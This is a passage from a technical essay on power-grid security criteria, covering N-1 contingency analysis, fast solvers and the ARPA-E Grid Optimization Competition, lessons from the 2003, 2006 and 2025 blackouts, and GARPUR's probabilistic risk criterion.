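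Once a planner has adopted criteria, it must write a corrective action plan if a study of a planning event shows a violation, and omitting the plan breaches another requirement. This gives planners a reason to prefer loose criteria, because stricter ones can oblige them to build something. NERC also cautions that a simulation in which every voltage meets the criteria does not confirm that the grid is secure.

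WECC goes further than NERC by requiring planners who depart from its defaults to explain in writing why their criteria will not lead to instability, cascading or overloaded equipment, on their own grid or a neighbour's. A formal specification could still let planners choose the number in a criterion, but require a proof instead of an explanation. They would have to prove that whenever a simulation meets the criterion, no relay, motor or generator disconnects unexpectedly in a more detailed model of their particular grid.

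### Spreadsheets and scripts

Grid companies already keep part of this material in machine-readable files. ERCOT's planners maintain a database of contingencies for stability studies in a standard spreadsheet format. They may supply an event as a Python program if a spreadsheet can't describe it accurately, for instance because it depends on a substation's detailed layout. CAISO collects voltage limits in a spreadsheet template, with a default for each voltage level, exceptions for individual busbars, and a yes-or-no flag for monitoring each one.

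These files encode the contingency list and some of the limits, but not the complete specification. ERCOT's 3% damping ratio and five-second deadline appear in the prose of its planning guide, so someone has to program them separately. A contingency written in Python is also harder to audit than a row in a table, because a verifier has to work out what the program does before using the result.

Information can also be lost between the file and the control room. CAISO's template lets transmission operators enter a time limit beside a voltage limit to show how long the equipment can withstand that voltage, but CAISO notes that its real-time contingency analysis does not use the entry.

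## Checking every listed failure on a continental grid

A grid with 10,000 lines, transformers and generators has 10,000 single losses to check and 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. The number of pairs doubles if the order matters, as it does for P6. Each case needs its own power flow calculation, because the power takes different routes in each. If one calculation took a hundredth of a second, one processor would check all the single losses in 100 seconds and all the pairs in almost six days. Only the single-loss checks would fit into the 15 minutes that European rules allow between N-1 checks.

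### Outage distribution factors

The DC model offers a shortcut for lines and transformers. When line $x$ disconnects, the flow on another line $y$ changes in proportion to what $x$ was carrying:

$$f_y' = f_y + L_{yx} f_x$$

Engineers call $L_{yx}$ a line outage distribution factor. It depends on the grid's layout and reactances but not on the flows, so a computer can calculate all the factors once and reuse them until the layout changes.

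Suppose three parallel lines carry 300 MW from A to B. Lines 1 and 2 carry 120 MW each, and line 3, with twice their reactance, carries 60 MW. If line 1 fails, two thirds of its flow moves to line 2 and one third to line 3:

$$f_2' = 120 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 120 = 200, \qquad f_3' = 60 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 120 = 100$$

If each line has a rating of 180 MW, this plan fails N-1, and it took two multiplications to find out. The same factors give the flow on line $m$ after the loss of two lines, $k$ and $j$:

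$$f_m' = f_m + \frac{(L_{mk} + L_{mj}L_{jk})f_k + (L_{mj} + L_{mk}L_{kj})f_j}{1 - L_{kj}L_{jk}}$$

For lines 1 and 2, the formula puts all 300 MW on line 3, as it should. If losing both lines would split the grid in two, the denominator is zero and the case needs separate treatment. *Fast Algorithm for N-2 Contingency Problem* (2012) used this formula to filter out pairs of lines that could not cause an overload.

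Graphics processors (GPUs) are well suited to this arithmetic because they do many simple calculations at once. *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) reports more than a million evaluations a second on grids with several thousand buses (the points in a model where lines, generators and customers connect). At that rate, evaluating all 49,995,000 pairs would take less than a minute.

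### Ranking and its blind spot

When computers were slower, engineers ranked contingencies by estimated severity and fully calculated only the worst. They still do this with AC models, and for pairs of losses they often start from the severity of each single loss.

*Minimum Bounding Sets for N-1-1 Branch Contingencies Under Thermal and Voltage Limits* (Thacker, 2026) gives a four-bus example of how this can go wrong. Losing either of two lines leaves the flow on a third at 1.7 MW, but losing both raises it to 30 MW. One of the two initially carries no power, so losing it alone has no effect. When the other fails, this line picks up the diverted power, and if it then fails too, that power moves to the third line. A ranking based on single losses would put this pair last.

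For each limit, Thacker's alternative calculates an upper bound on the flow that each pair could cause. It examines pairs from the highest bound down and stops when no remaining pair could break the limit or exceed the worst case already found. On public test grids of up to 2,869 buses, it found the same worst cases as an exhaustive search, with 130 to 3,800 times fewer flow evaluations.

This nearly supplies the proof missing from NERC's requirement R3.4, because it shows that the omitted pairs are no worse than the selected ones. But it covers only lines and transformers, and the guarantee holds only in linear models. Planners would also have to repeat the search whenever a remedy changed the network.

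### Checking a plan, finding one and proving it cheapest

Claims about fast solvers can refer to three different jobs. One is checking a given plan, which takes one power flow per contingency. These calculations are independent, so they can run in parallel on many processors, and a failed check identifies the contingency responsible.

Finding a secure plan is harder than checking one, because a single set of generator outputs has to pass every test. Aravena, Molzahn and colleagues (2022) note in *Recent Developments in Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* that with the AC equations the feasibility problem is strongly NP-hard even without contingencies. No known method is therefore fast in every case, and a secure plan may exist even when a solver fails to find one.

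To prove that a plan is the cheapest, researchers must rule out every cheaper one. They can get a lower bound on the cost by solving a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every workable plan and some impossible ones. If a workable plan costs no more than this bound, it is the cheapest. Often there is still a gap between the bound and the cost of the best plan found, and Aravena and colleagues know of no effective exact method for AC SCOPF.

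A safety verifier needs to do only the first job. A plan that passes is acceptable whether it came from an optimiser, a neural network or a guess. The exception is when a controller proposes shedding load because it has found no secure plan. Showing that no secure plan exists requires a separate proof, which a relaxation can sometimes supply, because if the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original.

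The DC model makes checking fast and exact, but the 100 MW transfer over the two 240 km lines would pass the check even though the voltage would collapse if one line failed. Hunkemöller, Westerbeck and colleagues (2026) warn in *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian* that linear models can break down when the grid is under stress, which is when operators most need the check.

An AC check has a smaller gap. The solver improves its answer step by step and stops when the powers at each bus nearly balance. *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow for Fast Contingency Analysis and Remedial-Action Assessment* (2026) uses a tolerance of 0.01 megavolt-amperes, which is tiny on a transmission grid. A strict proof would still need to show that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one.

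### Leaving out most of the constraints

AC SCOPF for a large grid can have hundreds of millions of variables and constraints if it includes every contingency. Solvers usually avoid writing out the whole problem:

1. They find a cheap plan for the intact grid.
2. They check it against the contingency list.
3. They add constraints for the contingencies that it fails.
4. They solve again, and repeat until the plan passes.

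Most contingencies never enter the optimisation. Omitting them does not reduce security if the final check covers the whole list, but a solver that screens the list by ranking at step 2 can miss a violation.

Decomposition, which Monticelli and colleagues used in 1987, gives each contingency its own small problem. According to Aravena and colleagues, it is not guaranteed to converge when used with the AC equations.

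### The Grid Optimization Competition

ARPA-E, a research agency of the US Department of Energy, ran a competition from 2018 to 2023 to test whether AC methods could replace the DC models that industry uses. In Challenge 1, 27 teams submitted programs for AC SCOPF, and the organisers ran them all on the same hardware, with up to 144 processor cores each. The final round had 352 problems on 17 synthetic networks and three real ones, the largest with 44,176 buses.

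Teams had 10 minutes to produce a plan in the real-time category and 45 minutes in the offline one. A second program then had two seconds per contingency to calculate the resulting state of the grid. The organisers had set no limit for this step in the first trial, and some programs ran for more than 90 hours. The table gives contingency counts for some of the synthetic networks, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Supporting ARPA-E Power Grid Optimization* (2024), and the longest checking time at two seconds per contingency.

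| Buses | Contingencies | Checking time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 693 to 761 | 25 minutes |
| 793 | 85 to 100 | 3 minutes |
| 2,000 | 2,421 to 2,535 | 1.4 hours |
| 10,000 | 8,893 to 9,677 | 5.4 hours |
| About 19,000 | 13,157 to 13,392 | 7.4 hours |
| About 24,500 | 3,200 to 3,703 | 2.1 hours |

Some of these lists are far from complete. A connected grid of 24,500 buses has at least 24,499 lines and transformers, so a list of 3,703 contingencies covers at most about 15% of them.

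The scoring also differed from N-1. Programs could break flow limits and leave power unbalanced in return for a penalty, and the quantity to minimise was roughly

$$\text{generation cost} + \text{penalty}_0 + \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\text{penalty}_c$$

where $\text{penalty}_0$ applies to the intact grid. N-1 requires every contingency to pass, but this formula takes an average. If a plan failed one contingency out of 10,000, the score included only a ten-thousandth of the penalty. The organisers chose penalties because an operator whose solver fails still needs some plan to follow. That is sensible for ranking solvers, but a good score does not certify that a plan is secure.

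The winning team, gollnlp, found the best known solution in 58% of cases. In the others, its solutions were on average 0.15% worse than the best known in the real-time category and 0.21% worse in the offline category. Second-place GO-SNIP found the best known solution in 20% of cases, and third-place GMI-GO in about 5%. All three teams ranked or screened contingencies to save time. "Best known" means the best that any team found, since the competition gave no credit for proving a plan optimal or a problem infeasible.

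Challenge 2 added adjustable transformers, flexible demand and, in some divisions, line switching, on networks of up to 31,777 buses. In 2022 the organisers reopened its 84 final problems with no limits on time or hardware. Teams improved every solution, but only four by more than 1%. GravityX, which ARPA-E's *Challenge 2 Additional Info* lists as the largest prize winner, found all four of those larger improvements. So the earlier solutions were probably close to optimal, although nobody proved it.

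Challenge 3 also included choosing which generators to switch on over the coming hours or days. *GO Competition Challenge 3* (Holzer, Elbert and colleagues, 2024) reports that YongOptimization found the best solution in 331 of 667 cases on networks of up to 23,643 buses. The problem used AC equations for the intact grid but only a DC model after a contingency, so it did not test voltages after a failure. Instead, it required reserves of reactive power.

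Contingencies had so little effect on the scores that some entrants largely ignored them, even though the organisers had included a penalty for the worst contingency alongside the average to give teams a reason to respect the limits. One anonymous team told the organisers it had paid contingencies little attention. *Managing power balance and reserve feasibility in the AC unit commitment problem* (2024) describes a method that left them out altogether and still produced high-quality solutions to most of the problems.

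### Solvers from 2025 and 2026

GPUs have since made AC SCOPF much faster on medium-sized grids. *An Augmented Lagrangian Method on GPU for Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (Pacaud, Nurkanović and colleagues, 2025) reports solving a case with 500 buses and 256 contingencies in under three minutes. Knitro, a leading commercial solver, took more than three hours on a CPU. Both programs put all 256 contingencies into one problem with almost a million variables. The GPU solver does not converge consistently on larger grids, and it failed on a 2,000-bus case with only 16 contingencies.

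Methods for checking failures have advanced further than methods for finding them. In November 2026, Hunkemöller and colleagues, who include staff of the European operators TenneT and Elia, published a method for running the full AC check on GPUs. Newton's method, the standard way to solve the power flow equations, needs a large matrix that changes with every outage. Their program inverts the matrix once for the intact grid, then applies a small correction for each missing line. The correction accounts for only 1–2% of the work. On transmission-scale grids, the program's time per contingency is competitive with that of a well-optimised program on 80 processor cores. GPUs therefore give operators another way to run the full AC check, but they do not make the DC shortcut obsolete.

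Neural networks can propose plans almost instantly, but some violate limits far more often than others. *Loop-OPF* (2026) tested a learned solver for preventive SCOPF on a 300-bus grid. Its plans met every tested limit to within 0.001 MW in all 2,000 cases. Two earlier learned methods did so in only 1.4% and 15.7% of cases, and their worst overloads after an outage averaged 18.4 and 12.7 MW. The test covered power balance, generator limits and line flows, but not voltage, and included outages of only the 32 most heavily loaded lines whose loss would not split the grid.

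A perfect score on 2,000 cases also doesn't rule out rare failures. A solver that failed on average once in 1,000 cases would have about a 14% chance of passing them all. But an operator doesn't have to rely on the solver's average performance, because checking each new plan against the 32 outages takes only 32 more power flows.

Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, use a neural network to turn a DC plan into an AC one. It is 40 times faster than the method they compare it with and adds less than 1% to the cost. The average violation is about 0.0001 in the model's units, but a few cases could still have serious violations, and the problem they solve does not include contingencies. Bounding the worst case is possible but much harder. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) cut the largest possible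 voltage violation on a 793-bus grid from 53 times nominal voltage to 0.35 times, which is still too much for normal operation.

Many of these tests exclude outages that split the grid. *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow* removes them before timing its solver. *Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning* (2026), which trains a program to select contingencies on grids of 60 and 118 buses, also removes them. A GPU solver in *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (2026) accepts such outages but does not solve the part that becomes isolated. This hardly matters if that part is a village on a single line. If it has its own power stations, a verifier has to check whether they can supply it, and the rest of the grid may be short of power too.

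### What market and control-room software checks

Most electricity markets still use the DC model because real-time runs typically have to finish in 5 to 15 minutes and full AC methods require a lot of computation, according to *Rapid Concurrent GPU-CPU Solvers for Scalable Unit Commitment in Large Power Grids* (2026). Their software limits line flows on the intact grid and after listed line outages. Holzer and colleagues explain that operators manage voltage separately by installing equipment that supplies reactive power, requiring certain generators to run and setting cautious flow limits. They expect this to become harder as wind and solar power create conditions nobody has studied in advance.

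The check usually represents the loss of a generator as a reserve requirement instead of running a power flow calculation for it. The requirement ensures that enough spare generation exists, but not that the lines can deliver it. In the two-line example, suppose A sends 100 MW under the preventive plan and B loses a 50 MW generator. Reserves at A could replace it, but the transfer would rise to 150 MW, and losing either line would then overload the other.

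Control rooms run a separate contingency analysis on the measured state of the grid, and this analysis can check voltage limits. It finds some of the problems that the market software misses, but only after the market has set the plan. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reports that two grid operators, the Southwest Power Pool and MISO, have deployed programs that Pearl Street Technologies developed for the competition's first two challenges.

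### How corrective actions enlarge the search

Corrective security adds a search for a suitable action after each contingency. If an operator may use up to three of 100 switches, there are 166,751 options for each contingency, including doing nothing. With 10,000 contingencies, that makes about 1.7 billion power flows. The DC shortcut, at a million power flows a second, would take 28 minutes, while an AC program that took a hundredth of a second for each would take more than six months.

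A verifier can avoid this search by requiring the controller to submit, with the plan, the action it would take for each contingency. The verifier then runs two power flows per contingency, one for the moments just after the failure and one for the state after the action. For 10,000 contingencies that is 20,000 calculations, which take 200 seconds on the same slow AC program. As She points out, these checks do not establish that equipment can carry out the action and sustain it. The full search is necessary only if the controller claims that no action would work.

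## Testing the rule against past blackouts

A blackout can happen because the grid was not meeting the N-1 rule, because the event was not on the contingency list $C$, or because the operator's model $F$ predicted the wrong result. The table shows which of these explanations apply to three large blackouts.

| Blackout | Was the grid meeting N-1? | Was the trigger on the list? | Would the operator's model have shown the result? |
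|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Yes, until an hour before the main cascade | Yes, the first lines failed one at a time | Probably, but the software was not working |
| Continental Europe, 2006 | Yes, until an operator opened a line | Yes, a single line | Probably, but nobody ran the calculation |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | The operator's checks had found that it was | The first loss probably was, but not all of them together | Probably not, because it assumed that generators followed the rules |

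### North America, 14 August 2003

This blackout affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began in northern Ohio, in the grid of the utility FirstEnergy.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force later simulated the grid as it stood just before 15:05 and found that it could withstand any one of more than 800 contingencies. One of them was the loss of the 345 kV Harding-Chamberlin line, which touched a tree and disconnected at 15:05. The grid survived that loss, as N-1 requires.

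FirstEnergy then had 30 minutes to make the grid secure again. Its operators did not know that they needed to, because their alarm software had failed at 14:14 without anyone noticing. MISO, their reliability coordinator, had been without a working contingency analysis since 12:15. A second 345 kV line hit a tree at 15:32 and a third at 15:41, and the uncontrolled cascade began just after 16:05.

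The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, so a utility with working alarms could have met the 30-minute deadline and still been unprotected at the second failure. The three lines were also carrying only 44%, 88% and 93% of their ratings when they touched the trees, so a program that compared currents with ratings would have flagged none of them.

### Continental Europe, 4 November 2006

E.ON Netz, a German operator, had agreed to switch off a double-circuit 380 kV line between Conneforde and Diele so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. According to the *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, then the association of continental operators, E.ON Netz and its neighbours had prepared for a switch-off at 01:00 on 5 November. E.ON Netz then moved it to the evening of 4 November, told the neighbours very late and did not properly check the new plan.

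At 21:29, E.ON Netz staff calculated the flows and found no limit violations. According to the timeline in doc.surf's *2006 European blackout*, they then assumed, without any calculation, that the grid would still meet N-1 after they opened the Conneforde-Diele line. The grid did not meet N-1 once the line was open, although UCTE (2007) says it had met the security standards until then.

Another line, from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, was now close to its limit. E.ON Netz ran one end and its neighbour RWE the other, with different protection settings at each end. E.ON Netz paid no specific attention to the difference. About half an hour later, its staff joined two busbars to relieve the line, but this increased the load and the line disconnected. The resulting cascade split the continental grid into three areas, as the European regulators' group ERGEG describes, and more than 15 million households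 lost power.

The trigger was the loss of one line, so a longer contingency list would not have helped. An N-1 calculation probably would have helped, but E.ON Netz also needed RWE's protection setting to know how close the line was to disconnecting. Nobody had simulated the busbar switching, a remedial action that would have failed the test for corrective security.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

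On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in the first European blackout caused by high voltage. A panel of 49 experts, mostly from grid operators and regulators, published its final report in March 2026.

The public evidence on N-1 comes from the Spanish operator's own checks. A power station in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before the blackout, and another replaced it overnight. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) says that the operator carried out security assessments in the morning and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. The operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), which has an obvious interest in this point, says the final report records that all its analyses showed that the grid met the security criteria. The research institute EPRI, working for the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, notes in its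 *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that no public report documents which analysis tools the control room had or how they performed. The grid had passed the operator's checks, but this does not establish that it would have survived every contingency on the list.

At 12:32:57 on 28 April 2025, a transformer in Granada, Spain, disconnected, along with 355 MW of mostly wind and solar generation. About 20 seconds later, 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, followed within about a second by 928 MW across five provinces. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes a chain reaction. Generators had been absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage down. When some disconnected, the voltage rose, and protection equipment disconnected more of them. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its AC connections to France and Morocco.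 Automatic load shedding could not stop the collapse, and EPRI warns that load shedding can sometimes make high voltage worse.

Red Eléctrica counts at least nine incorrect disconnections and calls the event "at least an N-9", which no N-1 rule would cover. But if each disconnection raises the voltage enough to cause the next, the later ones are consequences of the first, and a formal specification should put them in the model $F$ rather than the contingency list. It is unclear whether the loss in Granada would have been enough on its own, because the voltage was already rising and many small solar installations had also disconnected.

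Red Eléctrica's model would probably have missed the chain reaction that caused the 2025 Iberian blackout. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) explains that the operator's daily calculations always assume that generators meet their obligations. ENTSO-E found that some conventional power stations had not provided the required voltage control, and that many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Most renewable generators were following the rules, but those rules had them absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. According to Enlit, Spain had already seen similar gaps between expected and actual reactive power, so the operator's assumption was doubtful before the blackout.

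The voltage limits were also a problem. Spain permits up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, while Portugal permits up to 420 kV. The last control-room readings before the Badajoz loss were between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, all within the Spanish limit. In Granada, the transmission side was at only 417.9 kV when overvoltage protection disconnected the transformer. EPRI explains that many renewable plants connect through substations owned by third parties, where fast changes on the 400 kV side caused excessive voltage on the 220 kV side. A proof that covered only the transmission grid would miss these overvoltages.

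The remedial actions also interfered with one another. Earlier that day, Spanish and French operators had damped power oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing the flow between the countries, but these actions raised the voltage. Shunt reactors could have lowered it, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators could connect the rest only by hand, and they did not have time.

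Europe's official incident scale records no high-voltage violation in Spain for the blackout of 28 April 2025. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026) reproduces the relevant part of the final report, which says the voltage was above 110% of nominal for 16 seconds, while the scale requires more than 30. An alarm using this threshold would not have gone off before the grid collapsed.

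### Heavy tails

Three inquiries cannot establish how often large blackouts happen. Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole (2004), in *Evidence for self-organized criticality in a time series of electric power system blackouts*, analysed 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998. They found that the probability of a blackout larger than $x$ falls roughly as a power of $x$ when $x$ is large:

$$\Pr(\text{size} > x) \approx k\,x^{-\alpha}$$

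Statisticians call this a heavy tail. If one blackout in ten is larger than 1,000 MW and $\alpha = 1$, one in 100 is larger than 10,000 MW. If the sizes followed an exponential distribution instead, only one in ten billion would be that large. With $\alpha = 1$, blackouts of 10,000 to 100,000 MW also account for as much lost power in total as those of 1,000 to 10,000 MW, even though they are a tenth as common. The pattern must end at some size, because a blackout cannot exceed total demand.

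### Outages that are not independent

One reason for the heavy tail is that outages tend to happen together. Suppose each of two lines fails once a year. If the failures were independent, both lines would fail within an hour of each other about once in 4,400 years. But if one failure in 50 quickly causes the other line to fail, this happens about once in 25 years. A planner who multiplied the two failure rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 175.

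*Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (2017) studies this with 14 years of line outages from a large North American utility. The method treats outages as part of the same cascade if they come less than an hour apart, and splits each cascade into generations wherever there is a gap of more than a minute. If each outage leads to $\lambda$ more in the next generation on average, and $\lambda$ stays constant and below 1, the expected number of outages for each initial one is

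$$1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

This gives 1.25 outages when $\lambda$ is 0.2 and five when it is 0.8. Timing alone is not enough to tell whether the first outage caused the second or a storm caused both. This matters for a specification because a shared cause requires a longer contingency list, while an outage that causes another requires a better model.

Sometimes the second problem occurs before operators can deal with the first. In the Czech Republic in July 2025, a broken wire disconnected a 400 kV line. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) reports that generation in the area fell unexpectedly a couple of minutes later, which overloaded other lines and led part of the grid to collapse.

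### Simulating N-1 over decades

An N-1 study assumes a fixed grid, but real grids grow. If a new line creates spare capacity, traders and generators may use it, which shrinks the safety margin again. *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages* (Ren, Dobson and Carreras, 2008) simulates this process on a standard 118-bus test grid.

Each round of the simulation has four steps:

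1. Demand grows by 0.005%, which is about 1.8% a year if a round represents a day, and varies randomly around its average.
2. Some lines fail at random, and the program adjusts generation to keep the others within their limits, shedding load only if it has to.
3. Lines loaded to their limits may then fail too, and the program repeats the adjustment until no more do.
4. The program upgrades lines according to a reliability policy.

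The study compared two policies for upgrading lines. Under N-1, the program tested the ten most severe single-line losses before each round and upgraded any line that would overload. Under the alternative, it upgraded only the lines that had failed in a cascade with load shedding. The study ran 50,000 rounds and used the last 30,000, after the blackout statistics had stabilized.

Under N-1, 11.4% of rounds ended in load shedding, and the largest likely blackouts cut off about 20% of demand. The alternative produced more small blackouts but almost the same distribution of large ones. N-1 needed about four times as much line capacity per megawatt supplied as the alternative. Cutting the list from ten contingencies to one made small blackouts much more common, while extending it to 50 changed little.

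In this model, N-1 was an expensive way to prevent small blackouts and did little extra to prevent large ones. The alternative policy also strengthened the grid after every serious failure, so this result doesn't show that a grid with no reliability rule would do as well. Ren and colleagues chose the ten contingencies from the grid's initial state and never updated them, whereas real planners revise their lists. The simulation also used the DC model and left out voltage, faulty protection and human error, so it could not have reproduced the Iberian blackout and would have captured only part of the other two.

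Newer simulations share some of these limits. SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) covers a study in the journal *Joule* that examined billions of possible triggers on the European grid. The study found that blackout risk could rise as emissions fall, unless Europe spends an extra €1.1 to €2.5 billion a year on the grid. It also uses a linear flow model, which Miguel de Simón Martín, an electrical engineer at the University of León, considers a limitation given the Iberian blackout.

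### The case for N-1

N-1 covers the loss of specified equipment whatever the cause, so it can protect against events nobody predicted. FirstEnergy did not expect a tree to disconnect a line at 44% of its rating, but the grid survived because it was secure against losing that line for any reason. The spare capacity N-1 requires can also help with losses it does not specify. For example, a grid that can replace a 1,000 MW power station can often cope if a software fault disconnects 800 MW of solar farms in the same area.

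The rule is also easy to audit. After the 2003 blackout, investigators could rerun the test and determine almost to the minute when the grid stopped being secure, without first agreeing on any probabilities.

The blackouts that N-1 prevents are much harder to count than those that occur. When a line fails and nothing else happens, the control room logs it and nobody sets up an inquiry. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) puts the number of major outages at one or two a year worldwide, but there is no matching count of the failures that would have become blackouts on a less secure grid.

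Looking only at blackouts can also make the rule seem weaker than it is. EPRG (2024), a Cambridge energy research group, lists seven blackouts between August and October 2003 and notes that the grids were not under stress beforehand. But grids spend nearly all their time in a secure state, so some blackouts will start from one even if N-1 works well. Suppose a grid meets N-1 for 99.9% of the year, and half of its blackouts start during the other 0.1%. A blackout is then 999 times as likely to start in an insecure hour as in a secure one. Not all of that difference would be due to N-1, since grids are more likely to be insecure during storms, which cause blackouts in other ways too. To separate the effect of N-1 from that of storms, researchers would need hourly records of whether each grid was secure, including the hours when nothing went wrong.

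## Replacing the fixed list with a risk criterion

The N-1 formula contains no probabilities, so a line that fails every month counts the same as one that fails every 50 years, provided both are on the contingency list. ENTSO-E's *Biennial Progress Report on Operational Probabilistic Coordinated Security Assessment and Risk Management* (2023) loosely describes this as an assumption that all failures are equally probable. N-1 also does not measure how reliable the grid is. *Final Conference Proceedings* (Gjerde, Vafeas and colleagues, 2017) reports that operators who use N-1 do not usually calculate this.

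The proceedings come from GARPUR, an EU-funded project involving seven European grid operators and 12 research organisations. Between 2013 and 2017, they developed a criterion that replaces the fixed list with a calculation of probabilities and costs.

### The four parts of GARPUR's criterion

Wehenkel, Karangelos and colleagues (2016), in *Guidelines for implementing the new reliability assessment and optimization methodology*, begin with cost. The operator pays for a plan $u$ before anything fails. If contingency $c$ happens, the operator also pays for a remedial action $a_c$, and customers bear the cost of any interruption. The action itself may fail, so let $b$ stand for how it turns out. The operator should minimise the expected total:

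$$K_0(u) + \sum_{c}\pi_c\Big[K_1(a_c) + \sum_b \pi_{b|c}\, D(u,c,a_c,b)\Big]$$

Here $K_0$ is the cost of the plan and $K_1$ is the cost of the action. The contingency has probability $\pi_c$ over the next few minutes, or at most an hour, and each result of the action has probability $\pi_{b|c}$. The damage $D$ is the energy that customers go without, multiplied by the value of lost load, which is the cost to them of each missing megawatt-hour.

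Minimising this total could concentrate power cuts in a small, weak part of the grid, or occasionally leave a high risk of a very large blackout. The second part of the criterion therefore requires an acceptable outcome with high probability:

$$\Pr(\text{outcome} \in A) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

The guarantee that Dalrymple wants for AI systems has the same form. GARPUR's *Final Report Summary* gives the example of a 99.9% probability that no severe interruption occurs. Such a target needs a stated period, because a 99.9% probability for each hour would allow almost nine severe interruptions a year. Each operator also defines the acceptable set $A$, which may include minor losses of load.

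The third part deals with the number of possible failures, which is far too large to calculate in full. An operator may discard contingencies as long as their combined risk stays below a threshold $\Delta E$:

$$\sum_{c \,\notin\, C_{\text{kept}}} \pi_c \bar D_c \le \Delta E$$

where $\bar D_c$ is an upper bound on the damage that contingency $c$ could do under any plan. Suppose the two lines from A to B fail together once in 100 years, and the worst result is a ten-hour blackout of 180 MW. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the damage is $18 million and the risk is about $21 an hour. If $\Delta E$ is $50 an hour and the operator has discarded nothing else, this double failure can be left out. It has to return to the list once bad weather makes it more than about 2.4 times as likely. The discarding rule would supply the number missing from the European requirement to list such failures when their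 probability rises "significantly".

The fourth part applies when no plan meets the target. The operator then raises $\Delta E$ as little as possible, discarding further contingencies in order of risk, until a plan meets the target. N-1 leaves this choice to the operator's judgment.

A verifier could combine the target and the discarding threshold into one guarantee. If the probability of an unacceptable outcome from the kept contingencies is at most $\varepsilon$, and every unacceptable outcome costs at least $D_{\min}$, then

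$$\Pr(\text{outcome} \notin A) \le \varepsilon + \frac{\Delta E}{D_{\min}}$$

If $\Delta E$ is $50 an hour and $D_{\min}$ is $1 million, the second term is 0.005% an hour, which allows one extra unacceptable outcome about every 2.3 years. A threshold that seems small in dollars may therefore weaken the guarantee substantially.

Karangelos and Wehenkel, in *Probabilistic Reliability Management Approach and Criteria for Power System Short-term Operational Planning*, adapt the criterion to decisions that operators take hours earlier, such as starting another power station. The uncertainty is then mostly about weather, demand and renewable output. If $S_{\text{kept}}$ contains the scenarios that the planner has not discarded, the planner minimises

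$$C_P(u_P) + \sum_{s \in S_{\text{kept}}} \pi_s\, C_R(s,u_P)$$

where $C_P$ is the direct cost of the early decision $u_P$, and $C_R$ is the cost of operating the grid later in scenario $s$, including expected interruptions. The early decision must leave the control room at least one plan that meets its own security rule in every kept scenario. That rule can be GARPUR's criterion or ordinary N-1, so an operator could start using probabilities in planning without changing what the control room does.

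### N-1 as a special case

N-1 follows from GARPUR's criterion if one makes these choices:

| Part of the criterion | Choice that produces N-1 |
|---|---|
| Kept contingencies | A fixed list, $C$ |
| Remedial actions | They always work |
| Acceptable outcomes, $A$ | Everything within limits, $L$ |
| Required probability | 100% |
| Cost to minimise | Only the cost of the plan, $K_0(u)$ |

An outcome is certain only if it occurs after every contingency with a probability above zero. If certainty is required, the exact probabilities no longer matter, and the problem becomes finding the cheapest plan that satisfies the basic corrective form of N-1. Removing the remedial actions gives the preventive form.

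Under the general criterion, engineers no longer choose the list directly. Instead, they have to supply a probability and an upper bound on damage for each contingency, failure rates for remedial actions, a value of lost load, the set $A$, and the numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta E$. A program can apply these inputs exactly even if they are wrong.

### When security is worth its cost

In the two-line example, the cheapest plan without N-1 sends all 180 MW from A and costs $3,600 an hour. If either line fails, the other overloads and disconnects, and B loses its whole supply. Suppose each line fails once a year and the value of lost load is $10,000 per megawatt-hour. If blackouts last one hour, the expected damage per hour of operation is

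$$\frac{2}{8{,}760} \times 180 \times 1 \times \$10{,}000 \approx \$411$$

Corrective security adds $2,000 an hour to the cost of power, so on these numbers it isn't worth buying. But if blackouts last ten hours, the expected damage is $4,110 and corrective security is well worth buying. The table shows the hourly cost of each plan plus the expected damage, leaving out simultaneous failures of both lines.

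| Plan | Cost of power | Total with one-hour blackouts | Total with ten-hour blackouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security | $3,600 | $4,011 | $7,710 |
| Corrective, action always works | $5,600 | $5,600 | $5,600 |
| Corrective, action fails one time in ten | $5,600 | $5,630 | $5,897 |
| Preventive | $6,800 | $6,800 | $6,800 |

The decision changes at a blackout duration of about 4.9 hours, and real blackouts have been both shorter and longer. Full restoration took almost four hours in Victoria in 2007, while the South Australian blackout of 2016 lasted about eight. A specification could fix the duration precisely at either figure, but the choice would determine whether the controller protected B at all.

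The preventive plan is never the cheapest here. With ten-hour blackouts, it would cost less than the corrective plan only if the remedial action failed more than 40% of the time.

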